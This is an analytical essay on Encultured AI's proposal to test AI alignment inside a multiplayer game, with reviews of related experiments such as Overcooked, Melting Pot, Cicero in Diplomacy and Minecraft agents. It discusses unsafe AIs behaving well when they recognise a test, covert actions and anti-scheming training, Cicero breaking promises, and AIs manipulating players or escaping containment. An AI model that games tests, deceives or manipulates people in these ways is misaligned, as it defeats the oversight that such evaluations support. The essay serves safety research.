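Suppose a server has 1,000 players who each play ten hours a week. An AI builds a city with materials it takes without permission from 100 players' farms. Those 100 players quit, but the other 900 love the city and now play twelve hours a week each, so total playing time rises 8%, from 10,000 hours a week to 10,800. In a survey, 100% of current players would endorse the AI, but only 90% would if the survey included those who quit. A judge who treats theft from any player as a failure would reject the AI.

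The AI passes if the announcement is read literally, because it hasn't ruined the fun "for everyone". But given their interest in boundaries, the founders would surely have wanted the farmers to count. To count them, the researchers would have to set the rule before the test and follow up with everyone who was playing when the AI arrived, including those who stopped.

The words "end up" suggest a considered judgement, made after the consequences are clear. Waiting is sensible because players may hate a change at first and be grateful for it a month later. But a longer test also gives the AI more time to influence its judges. If it gradually persuades players that private farms are selfish, their later approval partly reflects that persuasion. Researchers could also ask a separate panel, who have not met the AI, to review what it did. The panel would be harder to manipulate but would know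 less about the game's customs, so a careful researcher would probably want the judgements of both the players and the panel.

What the test measures also depends on the AI's instructions. In the challenge to laboratories, the developer tells the AI to win people's endorsement, so the test measures whether it can do so when asked. Giving the AI an ordinary job, such as supplying a village with timber, would instead test whether it avoids harm that nobody has mentioned. This second test is closer to most real uses of AI. The announcement doesn't specify which instructions the experimental AI would get when it first entered the game.

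Even the game was undefined. Readers asked what players would do in it and what would make that fun, and one guessed that it would be a massively multiplayer online game (MMO), in which many people share one persistent world. The game's design affects the research because researchers can only observe the kinds of harm that the rules allow, and an AI can't steal, for example, in a game without property.

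### Rules for the company and its game

Encultured AI published six principles, which it hoped would set an example for other game companies. Two of them are to pursue fun, for the company's staff as well as its players. The founders wanted their developers' creativity and their users' sense of fun to drive most decisions about the product. They thought they would otherwise miss the chance to learn from a huge number of people how humans and AI should interact.

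The most important principle for the research committed the company to keeping the game open to experiments however the product developed. This would matter most if the game succeeded commercially, because the company would then have the most to lose, while researchers would get the best data from the large audience.

The founders also wanted to avoid teaching players bad lessons. They expected their game to reward cooperation over conflict more than other games do. If players demanded violence, the company might allow some, but only together with features that rewarded people and groups for finding ways to avoid it. For a testbed, this is better than banning violence, because an AI that can't attack anyone can't show that it chooses not to. But if the game rewards peace well, a purely selfish AI will also keep the peace. To distinguish it from an unselfish one, researchers would sometimes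 have to create situations where an AI could gain by attacking someone and expect to go unpunished.

Another principle was to make sure that nothing in the game could consciously suffer. The founders thought that the narrow AI systems of the time were unlikely to suffer. If that changed, they would try to prevent the suffering and promote standards for the whole industry. They did not propose a way to detect suffering, which remains an unsolved problem. Detection is harder in a game about caretaking, because simulated patients must show pain convincingly for helpers to practise on, and an observer would have to distinguish that display from actual suffering.

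The last principle was to avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until people can no longer contain it. The founders considered this extremely unlikely with the AI they planned to use, but they promised to be much more careful than other companies to prevent such an agent from forming inside the game and escaping onto the internet.

Some readers were more worried about the AI systems the company would deliberately let into the game. One warned that an AI agent that plans strategically and bargains with people needs close and continuous monitoring. Another pointed out that members of the public are easier to trick than experts, so a capable AI might use the players to achieve its goals. A third thought the project worthwhile only if the public game used well-vetted, closely watched models and researchers tested new models in separate high-security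 settings.

That last arrangement is sensible, but it changes the purpose of the game. An AI that has already passed a strict inspection is no longer the "experimental new AI" of the announcement, and the public game becomes a late check on systems that experts believe to be safe. It could still catch problems that a few experts would miss, such as a slow change in how thousands of people talk to each other. But the fewest people would interact with the most dangerous systems, so researchers would have little data about the cases that matter most.

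### Fun as a business incentive

A for-profit company could abandon all of these principles under commercial pressure, but the founders argued that the pressure would mostly push in the right direction. Users pay for what they find fun, and a world full of people having fun is a good place to see whether an AI spoils things for them. So a company that grows by giving players more fun also improves its testbed.

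A game studio has a commercial reason to detect a bad AI after it arrives, find the cause of its behaviour and remove it, because the studio loses customers when an AI burns down their houses in the game. Players would also complain more quickly and honestly than the customers of most other businesses.

The case for letting AI into the game is much less convincing. Researchers learn the most from experiments that might go wrong, which a studio has strong reasons to avoid. A sensible manager would admit only systems that had been predictable and reliable elsewhere. The company could reduce this conflict by running experiments on separate servers for volunteers and by restoring anything an AI destroyed. But players who volunteer to play with unpredictable AI are unusual, and players who know their house will be restored have less reason to mind losing it, so these protections would make their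 reactions less like those of people with something at stake.

Encultured told the reader who had asked how it would compete that alignment testing might be "straightforwardly upstream" of what players want. In other words, players want AI characters that understand them and behave well, and a studio has to solve part of the alignment problem to make such characters. The founders had similarly argued in their first post that trustworthy products are more valuable.

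Later developments in the industry give this some support. Fortune (2024) described a demonstration of *Mecha BREAK*, a game about battling war machines, in which players can ask a mechanic called Martel to repaint their machine instead of going through menus. Artificial Agency, a Canadian company, had built an engine that lets developers bring AI into any part of a game. So studios see commercial value in AI that responds to what players say. But Ike Nnole, a marketing manager at Nvidia, which makes the technology behind Martel, said the company had used small language models to make its characters respond faster. Players of that game want a quick and obliging mechanic, and they gain nothing from knowing what a much more powerful system would do if it could seize control. A studio that paid to find out would be spending money its competitors could put into their games.

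Profit and safety therefore overlap only on the faults that players notice and dislike. A character that deceives players but keeps them happy does the studio no commercial harm, at least until someone discovers the deception.

A reader of the 11 August post disputed the premise that people pay for fun, arguing that game companies have an incentive to make their games as addictive as they can without putting off new users or causing some other backlash. People keep paying for games for reasons besides enjoyment, including habit and the fear of losing what they have built up. The founders knew that a company can prosper by serving its customers badly, since they rated education lower for a version of this problem. Yet they gave games an unqualified yes for safe growth, which is the weakest entry in their table.

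The objection also threatens the test. If researchers measured fun by hours played or money spent, an AI that hooked people on the game would score highly. They would have to ask players, preferably some time after they stopped playing, whether they were glad they had spent their time on it. A company that took the answers seriously would sometimes have to give up revenue. The founders said they cared about the game's "intrinsic moral value" as a positive experience for people, so they would probably have accepted this in principle. But their announcement contains no pricing model, and how much revenue they would have to give up depends heavily on whether the game earns its money from a single purchase or from players who can't stop buying things.

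Another reader thought the product had to be good for the world apart from any experiments it made possible. A different commenter gave an example of how it might not be. Gamers' demand for realism helps pay for more powerful computer hardware, which AI developers also use. The commenter suggested an art style that runs on modest machines. This was a good suggestion because the company was starting with a physics engine, and detailed simulation of soft bodies needs a lot of computing power. But the objection is minor, since one game would have a tiny effect on the demand for hardware.

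Someone else asked how the company's goals differed from those of existing cooperative games such as *Stardew Valley*, where players can run a farm together, and *Satisfactory*, where they can build a factory. These games support the founders' case by showing that people will pay for peaceful cooperation. But their makers did not design them as testbeds where researchers could introduce experimental AI and study how players react.

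They may also be too harmonious. When everyone on a farm profits from the harvest, even a selfish AI has a reason to help with it. Researchers learn more from a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two farmers who share a river, for instance, might both want the dam repaired but each want more of the water. A commenter who designs such games said they are the ones that allow honest negotiation, and warned that a new genre takes far more design work than people expect. Encultured AI would have needed enough conflict in its game to test an AI, while still making the game pleasant enough to sell.

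On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked about the board of directors, the investors and any governance mechanisms for conflicts between the company's finances and its mission, but nobody answered there. Even if Encultured AI was a public benefit corporation, that status would not have obliged its directors to keep a costly experiment running. Without some further mechanism, the commitment to experiments depended on the founders keeping control of the company and sticking to their original intentions.

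## Whether behaviour in a game shows that an AI is safe

Keeping the experiments running would have been worth the money only if an AI's behaviour in the game was evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The plan relies on two inferences. The first, which Encultured AI stated explicitly, is that people should not let an AI act on its own in the real world if it ruins the game. The second is that if people end up endorsing how an AI played, that is some evidence in its favour. This is only implied by the challenge the founders hoped to set for leading laboratories, but it has to be at least partly true for a laboratory to gain much by passing.

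### What a failure proves

A failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because an AI that wants people to trust it has no reason to fake a failure. If an AI strips a village of its timber while the villagers protest, either it doesn't care about them or it can't tell that they mind. A developer would want to know about either fault before giving it control of a real warehouse. The founders' case is also stronger because rejecting a harmless AI delays a product, while releasing a dangerous one could do irreversible damage.

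There would still be false alarms. A well-meaning AI might win every contest until the human players saw no point in competing. That would ruin a game, but few people would object to a warehouse robot that stacked boxes better than anyone else in the building. The AI might also treat robbery as part of the game. People who would never rob a neighbour rob other players in games, and an AI that has learned from human writing may have picked up the same convention.

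Researchers could investigate by giving the AI a similar task in a setting that doesn't look like play, such as dividing supplies among the staff of a simulated office. If it stopped grabbing things, they would have reason to think it had done so in the game partly because it was a game. But it might also have become more careful because the office looked more like a test.

### What a pass proves

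The value of a pass depends on how often dangerous systems would pass too. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 candidate systems enter the game and 20% of them are unsafe to release. The 800 safe ones ruin the game 5% of the time, through clumsiness or bad luck. The 200 unsafe ones ruin it 60% of the time if they don't recognise that they are in a test, but only 10% of the time if they do, because they restrain themselves.

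| | Unsafe AIs don't recognise the test | Unsafe AIs recognise the test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AIs that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe AIs that pass | 80 | 180 |
| Chance that an AI that passed is unsafe | 80/840 = 9.5% | 180/940 = 19% |
| Safe AIs that fail | 40 | 40 |
| Unsafe AIs that fail | 120 | 20 |
| Chance that an AI that failed is unsafe | 120/160 = 75% | 20/60 = 33% |

Before the test, each candidate had a 20% chance of being unsafe. A pass roughly halves that chance if unsafe systems don't know they are being tested, but barely changes it if they do. If they know, a failure is also weaker evidence, but a system that fails would still have a one-in-three chance of being unsafe, which is reason enough to keep it under supervision.

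In both columns, a failure is evidence that an AI is unsafe, because unsafe systems fail more often than safe ones. But the reverse is possible. Suppose the safe systems also know that they are in a game, conclude that nothing real is at stake, and play so roughly that they ruin it 15% of the time, while the unsafe ones, trying to look good, still ruin it 10% of the time. Then 120 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones fail, so an AI that failed has only a 14% chance of being unsafe, which is lower than before the test. The founders' first inference is therefore more reliable than their second, but it too depends on what the AI believes about its situation.

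Repeating the test helps much less when unsafe systems are aware of it. Each pass multiplies the odds that an AI is unsafe by the unsafe systems' pass rate divided by the safe systems' pass rate. With the original numbers, that factor is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, when the unsafe systems are unaware of the test, and four passes in a row would bring the chance that the AI is unsafe below 1%. When they are aware, the factor is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and getting below 1% would take sixty passes in a row. About 95% of safe systems would fail at least once in sixty tests.

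Even this is optimistic, because it treats the games as independent. An AI with a reason to hide its intentions in the first game has the same reason in the second.

### Whether the AI would know

Donald, a commenter on Encultured AI's announcement, argued that any human-level AI would certainly recognise the test, because the players would be random members of the public who would make almost no attempt to keep it secret. Once it did, Donald saw basically no reason to expect the AI's behaviour in the game to match its behaviour in reality.

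The founders had made secrecy even harder. In its first post, Encultured AI promised that users would know about the experiments, as decent treatment of participants requires. The company also published on the open web what it would consider a failure, and developers get much of the text they use to train AI there. Its challenge to laboratories begins with an instruction to play the game in a way people will endorse, so an AI that receives it doesn't have to infer anything.

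In 2022 this was mostly a worry about future systems. Researchers have since measured evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. They asked several leading models how likely each one was to come from a test.

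The best of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. People scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is discouraging for testing an AI in a game, where it acts all the time. The models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

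Those models answered a direct question about whether they were looking at a test. A model might answer correctly when asked but never consider the question otherwise, or consider it and behave no differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) addressed Donald's worry more directly. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. They trained two of OpenAI's models to read and reason about principles against such behaviour before acting. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of test situations.

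However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test of alignment. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and that a lack of awareness made them more common. Some of the improvement in the models' behaviour may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and nobody can say exactly how much. A developer who trained an AI to do well in Encultured's game would have the same difficulty interpreting a rising score.

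Donald's conclusion is still too strong. An AI can recognise a test and still fail it, because it misjudges what people want or cannot restrain itself, and that failure is informative. An AI that knows it is being watched may also behave well out of habit, as a careful driver does during a driving test. The experiments show that awareness of being tested affects behaviour in some models, but not that behaviour under test is unrelated to behaviour elsewhere.

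The company could also have kept its promise to players without telling the AI much. Patients in a medical trial agree to take part without knowing who gets the drug. Players could likewise agree to experiments in general without knowing which characters were experimental or when researchers were collecting data. If AI characters were an ordinary part of a commercial game for years, an AI would have trouble distinguishing a test from normal play.

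But the AI would still know that it was in a game. If it planned to misbehave only when it controlled something real, such as a power station, it could behave well in every session, whether or not anyone was evaluating it. Blinding can't prevent this, even if the players keep the experiment secret, because the AI can still tell that the world is virtual.

Donald suggested a different compromise, in which a few AI experts interact with the system under tight controls. The AI might then be clever enough to be useful but not clever enough to realise that it is in a box. However, Donald noted that having so few participants would make it hard to collect enough training data. Expert testers might also reveal that they are testing the AI, for example by repeatedly leaving valuables unguarded and watching from a hiding place.

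If the AI writes out its reasoning, researchers can check whether it mentioned being tested when it passed a test, and give that result less weight if it did. This works only as long as the AI writes down what influences it. If developers punished every mention of testing, the AI might stop mentioning tests while still noticing them.

### Good conduct from other aims

A reader of Encultured AI's first post thought the company was assuming that inner alignment was either no problem or easy to solve. Inner misalignment occurs when training produces a system whose aims differ from the ones its developers were rewarding. This can happen because training can only reward what a system does, and different aims can lead to the same actions. The reader expected deception and power-seeking by default because of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that systems with very different goals may all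 seek resources and freedom from interference, since these are useful for almost any goal.

A game would be a good way to find one kind of inner misalignment. Suppose developers train a helper to return lost property, and in training the owners always stand beside their own houses. The helper may have learned to carry each object to the nearest house. It would then fail, without hiding anything, when an owner was away from home. A game full of players doing unexpected things would expose this mistake quickly, and probably many others that the developers would never have thought to test for.

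The dangerous case is a helper that understands what people want but has different goals, and can predict that they would retrain it or switch it off if it openly disobeyed. It has a reason to return every lost object in the game, and adding more players and stranger situations doesn't remove that reason. In the invented numbers, this helper is one of the unsafe systems that recognise the test, so it can be expected to build up a long record of good deeds.

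Researchers could tempt such a system by giving it an apparent chance to seize the village unobserved. If it takes the chance, they have learned something important. If it doesn't, it may be trustworthy, or it may not care about a village that exists only in a game. The founders wanted "low-stakes" settings because mistakes there do little harm. But an AI with ambitions outside the game also has little to gain by revealing them inside it, so its good behaviour there is less informative.

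The founders' best answer would have been to avoid relying on behaviour alone. Interpretability was among the subjects they wanted researchers to study on the platform. If researchers can examine what happens inside an AI while it decides whether to return a purse, they may be able to tell whether it is tracking the owner's wishes or the chance of getting caught. The game would provide realistic situations in which to do this, but adding more players would not show whether the interpretability tools are good enough.

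The reader also overstated what instrumental convergence shows. It explains why a system that plans towards distant goals might seek power, but it doesn't establish that training usually produces such systems. An AI could fall short of its developers' intentions in many small ways without having a secret plan. The game would be well suited to finding those shortcomings, which would be useful even to people convinced that deception is the greater danger.

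### Systems more capable than their judges

Another commenter on the announcement asked whether the kind of alignment that can be tested through behaviour in a game was unrelated to scalable alignment, meaning alignment that still holds as AI systems become much more capable. Nobody answered under the post. The question deserved a reply because the test depends on people's endorsement, and people can endorse only what they understand.

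An AI might reform the game's currency so that prices settle and trade increases. The players could be delighted without noticing that the new rules will leave the AI owning most of the land in a year. If a person proposed the same scheme, an economist among the players might notice. But if the AI is a much better economist than any of the players, their approval shows only that they liked the effects they could see. With expert players, the AI has to be more capable before this problem arises, but it can still arise.

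A game has some advantages over an ordinary trial. The server keeps complete records, so researchers can trace the land sales afterwards. They can also copy the world, run it forward quickly with simulated players, and see what the reform leads to before asking the real players what they think of it. The judges then assess an outcome, which is easier than assessing a plan. This doesn't help if the plan succeeds only outside the game or takes longer to unfold than the researchers are prepared to simulate.

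A game can also separate power from intelligence, which rarely happens outside games. Researchers could take an AI whose moves they understand and let it build ten times as fast as anyone else, see the whole map, or survive any attack. It would then be in roughly the position that worries people about advanced AI, surrounded by weaker parties who can't stop it. It would be useful to know whether it still asked before taking wood from someone's yard.

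That would be the best use of the game for this purpose, but the result would apply only to the AI the researchers tested. A later system might have different aims or find options the earlier one missed, so it would need its own test. Designers often test small models to learn how large structures behave, but they have equations that relate the two. Nobody has an equivalent for the values of AI systems. The commenter's word "unrelated" is therefore probably wrong, but nobody knows what the relation is.

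### Whether the test itself is safe

The readers' worry that a capable AI would trick ordinary players also matters for the safety of the test. Donald thought that a superintelligent AI could persuade even MIRI's staff to let it out of any box, so replacing the public with experts would protect only against weaker systems. Manipulation inside the game is part of what researchers want to observe, and they can log every attempt there. But the players also have email accounts, jobs and bank cards, and if an AI persuaded one of them to do it a favour outside the game, the test would have caused a real incident.

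An AI that recognises the test may look for ways to raise its score instead of behaving well. In a game where the score is human approval, this would mean manipulating the people who give that approval.

The founders promised to keep self-improving agents from reaching the internet, which was reasonable for a game built on the AI of 2022. But their larger hope was that leading laboratories would one day enter their own systems in the game, and a much more capable AI would need stricter containment.

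An AI in Encultured's world would need very little access to anything outside the game. It could run on a separate machine, receive a description of its surroundings and send back moves, with no way to run other programs or open a web page. Even then, a bug in the game's software could give the AI more access than anyone intended.

The harm an AI could do depends on what it can reach, regardless of whether its setting is called a game or a test. In an online game with a large audience, it can always reach the players.

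A studio could vet the models it lets into the public game and also restrict what an experimental AI may say, for example by limiting it to a list of approved phrases or having a moderator read each message before a player sees it. Either restriction would make manipulation harder, but it would also remove most of the conversation through which an AI might gradually change a community's habits, and the founders particularly wanted to detect that kind of harm.

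## What experiments in other game worlds have found

Other researchers have put AI systems into games set in kitchens, orchards and wars, sometimes with people and sometimes only with other AIs. Most of them tried part of the test that Encultured AI described, though none ran all of it, and their results suggest which parts can work.

### Sharing a kitchen

*Overcooked* is a popular video game about chefs who have to work together. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version to test whether AIs that cooperate well with each other also cooperate with people. Most of the team worked at Berkeley, and they thanked colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch held a position, for feedback.

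Two players earn 20 points by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, and delivering it in a dish. The researchers designed five kitchens. One is so cramped that the players keep bumping into each other, and in another neither player can finish a soup alone.

Developers often train game-playing AI by self-play, in which the AI practises with copies of itself. This has produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play works in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes can only help the AI. In their example, an AI picks a move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, the AI aims for a joint plan worth 8 points, but the human partner makes a mistake and the pair get 1.

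As an alternative to self-play, the researchers trained an AI to cooperate with a program that imitated human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained the imitator on half of the data. They trained a second imitator on the other half to stand in for people in the first tests. AIs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in. The AI trained with the first imitator did much better with the stand-in than the self-play AIs did.

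To test the AIs with real people, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant played in all five kitchens with one of three AIs. The AI trained on human data scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two AIs in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation.

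The researchers guessed that the gap shrank because people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the AIs trained without human data tended to keep going round in one direction, colliding with people until the people gave way. Once a person learns to step aside, the pair delivers more soup and scores higher. This matters for Encultured's plan because a game's score can be high even when only the humans are adapting.

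Everyone in that experiment also wanted the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considered a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The AI had trained with varied AI partners, but all of them were trying to make the most profitable soup. It ignored the player's preference and added onions to the tomatoes, and the mixed soup matched no order and earned nothing. The paper proposed training with partners who have many kinds of preferences, including ones that lose them points. That helps with preferences the developers have thought of, but players in an open game world would keep inventing new ones.

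Some experiments have also asked players for their opinions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had 25 people play with four AIs and rate them on seven-point scales. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only the AI trained with CoMeDi, the paper's own method, beat the average score of 3.25 that people got with an expert human partner. The result was barely significant (p = 0.045), as one might expect with so few people. The ratings are a small version of the endorsement that Encultured wanted, but they come from people who had only just started playing with the AI.

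Researchers still use this test. In *CooT* (2025), participants played seven games with seven different agents in each of three kitchens, with instructions to serve as many orders as possible. This is an efficient way to compare partners, but it leaves no time for friendships, grudges or customs to develop.

### Meeting strangers

Encultured also wanted to know whether an AI could join a group and learn its ways. DeepMind had already built a test for part of this, without any people. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) described 21 small game worlds and more than 80 test scenarios, for two to sixteen players. In *Clean Up*, for example, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and each player has an incentive to leave the cleaning to others.

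A group of AIs first trains together in one of these worlds. The researchers then place some of them among unfamiliar bots, without further training. In "visitor" scenarios, the AIs from the group are a minority and often need to notice and follow the local conventions. In "resident" scenarios, they are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. A third kind of scenario fills the world with copies of one AI to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

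The visitor scenarios come close to the cultural test that Encultured had in mind, except that the bots' habits are fixed, whereas people would also change theirs in response to the AI. Designing a new test world takes about as much work as designing a new computer game, but researchers can run many tests in one world by changing the bots.

Many of the AIs did well with their training partners and badly with strangers. Leibo and colleagues compared three training methods, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that rewarded every AI for the whole group's success. On average the prosocial AIs scored lower, because they had learned to cooperate by playing only with other cooperators, and the selfish bots exploited them. But in *Clean Up*, only prosocial AIs did significantly better than chance. In two kitchens modelled on *Overcooked*, none of the AIs did better than chance, even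 with their training partners.

A developer who simply rewarded generosity would therefore have produced an AI that players in Encultured's world could fleece. That is a fault, but a different one from ruining the game for others, and Melting Pot's main score doesn't distinguish them. It is the average reward of the AIs under test and leaves everyone else out. Leibo and colleagues suggested two extra measures for anyone interested in practical use. One is the average reward of the bots that share the world with the AIs, which they thought might indicate how the AIs would affect people. The other is how equally the bots share that reward:

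Q = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| ) / ( 2m Σᵢ rᵢ )

Here m is the number of bots and rᵢ is the reward of bot i, with negative rewards counted as zero. Suppose six villagers usually pick 20 apples each, so Q is 1. After two AI visitors arrive, three villagers pick 34 apples each and the other three pick 10 each. The visit looks like a success if judged only by the average, which has risen from 20 to 22, but Q has fallen to 1 − 432/1,584, or about 0.73.

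Something similar happened in Melting Pot's version of Chicken, a game in which two players get the worst result if neither backs down. Prosocial AIs greatly increased the bots' average reward but made rewards slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a cooperative AI to take advantage of. Encultured could have measured both average reward and equality on its own server. But these measures only cover rewards the game gives, and players may care about things that earn no reward, like a view or a crooked vegetable patch.

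The first version of Melting Pot left out language and games involving physics, both of which mattered a great deal to Encultured. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) revised and enlarged the collection three months after Encultured announced its game. Most of the scenarios are mixed-motive games.

Researchers later held a contest using these worlds. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analysed the entries by describing which cooperative abilities each scenario requires and estimating each entry's abilities from its pattern of scores. A game studio would need a similar method, because the developer of an AI that annoyed players would want to know whether it had failed to understand a local rule or had understood and ignored it.

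### Bargaining with people

On 19 August 2022, the day after Encultured announced its game, Meta entered an AI called Cicero in an anonymous online league for the board game *Diplomacy*. In the game, seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate in private, then move at the same time. Players need allies but can't fully trust them, because promises aren't binding.

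*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that the AI Cicero played 40 games, sent 5,277 messages and scored more than twice the human players' average. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. So by the end of 2022 an AI could take part in a long, conversational game with the public, at least one with a small board and strict rules.

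Training Cicero took a lot of human data. Meta had earlier used self-play to train an AI that was superhuman in two-player *Diplomacy*. It did badly in games with several people because its habits didn't match what potential allies expected, which is much the same problem as in the kitchens. For Cicero, Meta used records of 40,408 games with conversation, containing nearly 13 million messages, and penalised the AI in training for straying too far from human play. Encultured's game would have had no such records when it opened. An AI with no experience of the game's players might have failed because it didn't know their conventions, and researchers would have had to allow for that before concluding anything about its values.

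Cicero was designed to be fairly honest. One part of the system planned its moves, and a language model then wrote messages that matched the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues accepted that this might give away an attack, and used filters to reduce that risk. However, Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version. It could therefore make a promise that matched its plan, then break it because the plan had changed before everyone moved.

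Researchers have disputed whether this makes Cicero deceptive. In a 2023 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues accused it of planned betrayals. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to measure the behaviour. They counted a broken commitment whenever a player agreed to a move but didn't make it, and persuasion whenever a player made a move that someone else had suggested and that wasn't in the player's original plan.

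A researcher in Encultured's world would have faced the same laborious task of comparing an AI's promises with the server's records. For *Diplomacy*, annotators worked through 8,878 utterances, about half of which contained no information about moves, to train a program that extracts promises from conversation. The program scored 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human annotations. Conversation in an open world would be harder to analyse because it lacks *Diplomacy*'s fixed list of places and possible moves.

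Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players, but it was less deceptive than the people and less persuasive. This doesn't refute the accusation, because a player who lies less often than its opponents may still have betrayed some of them. The two sides also define deception differently. Wongkamjan and colleagues include an unannounced change of mind, reasoning that the ally still acts on a false belief. That seems the right definition for someone whose village burns down because a guard changed its mind, but judging the guard's character requires knowing whether it lied or changed its mind later.

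To measure how much the talking had helped, the researchers also ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could send messages. Some games allowed normal conversation, some allowed only messages about moves, and in the rest the three copies sent random messages from old games. The best kind of communication gained a player 0.2 territories over random messages, and the uncertainty was large enough that the true gain could have been zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 territories.

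Cicero's victories are therefore poor evidence that it was good at cooperating, because a brilliant tactician can win whether it treats its allies well or badly. Encultured was right to look for a measure other than winning.

The people in these later games could reliably identify Cicero, but they were paying attention because the researchers had asked them to guess which players were AIs. Even so, hiding an experimental AI among a game's ordinary AI characters would probably work only if they all talked similarly.

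*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* gave *Diplomacy* agents a way to agree on binding contracts, which prevent broken promises. It also studied what makes communication trustworthy when agents can mislead each other. A game server could easily enforce such contracts. This would protect players, but researchers would learn nothing about an AI's honesty from promises it could not break.

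### Agents that talk

By 2024, language models had made it much easier to fill a game with characters that could hold a conversation. In Project Sid, the start-up Altera put groups of up to about a thousand AI agents into *Minecraft*. The agents took on specialised jobs, followed and changed collective rules, and spread a religion. Of all these experiments, this one came closest to producing a shared culture. But no humans lived among the agents, and their language models had been trained on enormous amounts of writing about jobs, taxes and churches. The agents may have been reproducing familiar stories about villages, so their success doesn't show that they could learn customs that nobody had written down.

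*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reported on a 2024 contest that applied Melting Pot's approach to language-model agents. Concordia is software for simulating social situations in text. The contestants' agents had to deal with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive situations. Some agents did very well in particular scenarios, but few did well across scenarios with different structures and social settings. Agents failed when they lost track of their goals, behaved selfishly, or were inconsistent because of their underlying language model.

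Those results make a pass in any single game world less convincing. An AI that behaves well in one village may behave badly in the next, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Encultured would have needed many communities with different rules, or a way to change the rules often. Concordia's scenarios are easy to vary because they consist of words, but for the same reason they can't test how an AI handles an injured body. The contest's report listed gestures and other non-verbal communication as future work.

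Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) has the opposite strengths. It combines the company's Gemini model with the ability to move and act in three-dimensional games, including some it did not train on, and it can discuss a task with the person giving the instructions. But it works as one person's obedient companion rather than as a member of a community, and the main measure is whether it completes the task, which doesn't show whether others were happy with how it did so. SIMA 2 still weakens the case for building a new world just so that AI can act in it, because existing games now serve that purpose, although few of them model soft bodies.

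Much earlier, EleutherAI, an open research group, had started *Alignment MineTest*, which adapted an existing game engine, a cheaper approach than building a new game. The project used Minetest, a free engine similar to *Minecraft*, to study alignment and especially corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. The group was mainly interested in agents that weren't based on language modelling, which had come to dominate the field. Most of the early work went into connecting learning agents to the engine. Encultured would have had to do this too, as well as design a game that people wanted to play.

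### Proposals to try again

In 2024, two discussions among alignment researchers led back to Encultured's idea. The first began on 1 August, when Soto (2024) called for experiments on whole populations of AI agents in *The need for multi-agent experiments*. Theoretical models leave out details that may matter only at scale, and Soto thought large simulations might show which rules, audits or ways of negotiating prevent outcomes such as one group seizing power. A reader suggested running the experiments in video games that already had players, perhaps on a *Minecraft* server. The reply was that they had come back to Critch's original idea for Encultured.

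Soto expected fast AI agents to deal with each other far more than with the rest of the world, which would let a simulation model everything else only roughly. Such a simulation would suit a study of Critch's production web, where the danger comes from companies trading among themselves, but it would be less helpful for finding out what people will tolerate.

Soto worried most that results from short, simple experiments might not carry over to the real world. More realism would help, but the obvious way to make an experiment as rich as the internet is to connect the agents to it, which is dangerous if they are capable enough. Soto also expected to need AI to help evaluate the records, because a thousand agents produce more conversation than any research team can read.

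The second discussion, that November, was about *Minecraft*. A forum user had seen amusing reports of language models playing it, in which an AI asked for wood chopped down the player's tree house, and an AI asked to keep a player safe tried to wall the player in. The user proposed training an AI only on clear-cut goals, such as filling a chest with gold, to make it a strong player. Researchers would separately apply an alignment method whose training data contained no *Minecraft*, then put the AI on a server with people and see whether the game was still fun. The user later added a link to Encultured's announcement as related work.

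*Minecraft* suits this test because it has no clear way to win. An AI can be excellent at gathering wood and still treat other players badly, whereas in chess it is hard to say what a capable but misaligned player would do differently from a capable aligned one.

One commenter pointed out a flaw in the tree-house story. The agents people were using could issue a command to mine wood without finding or looking at any first. An AI might therefore destroy a tree house it had never seen, and a poorly designed interface would look like a lack of respect for property. If an AI that plays through a screen and ordinary controls, as SIMA 2 does, destroyed a tree house, the interface would be a less likely explanation.

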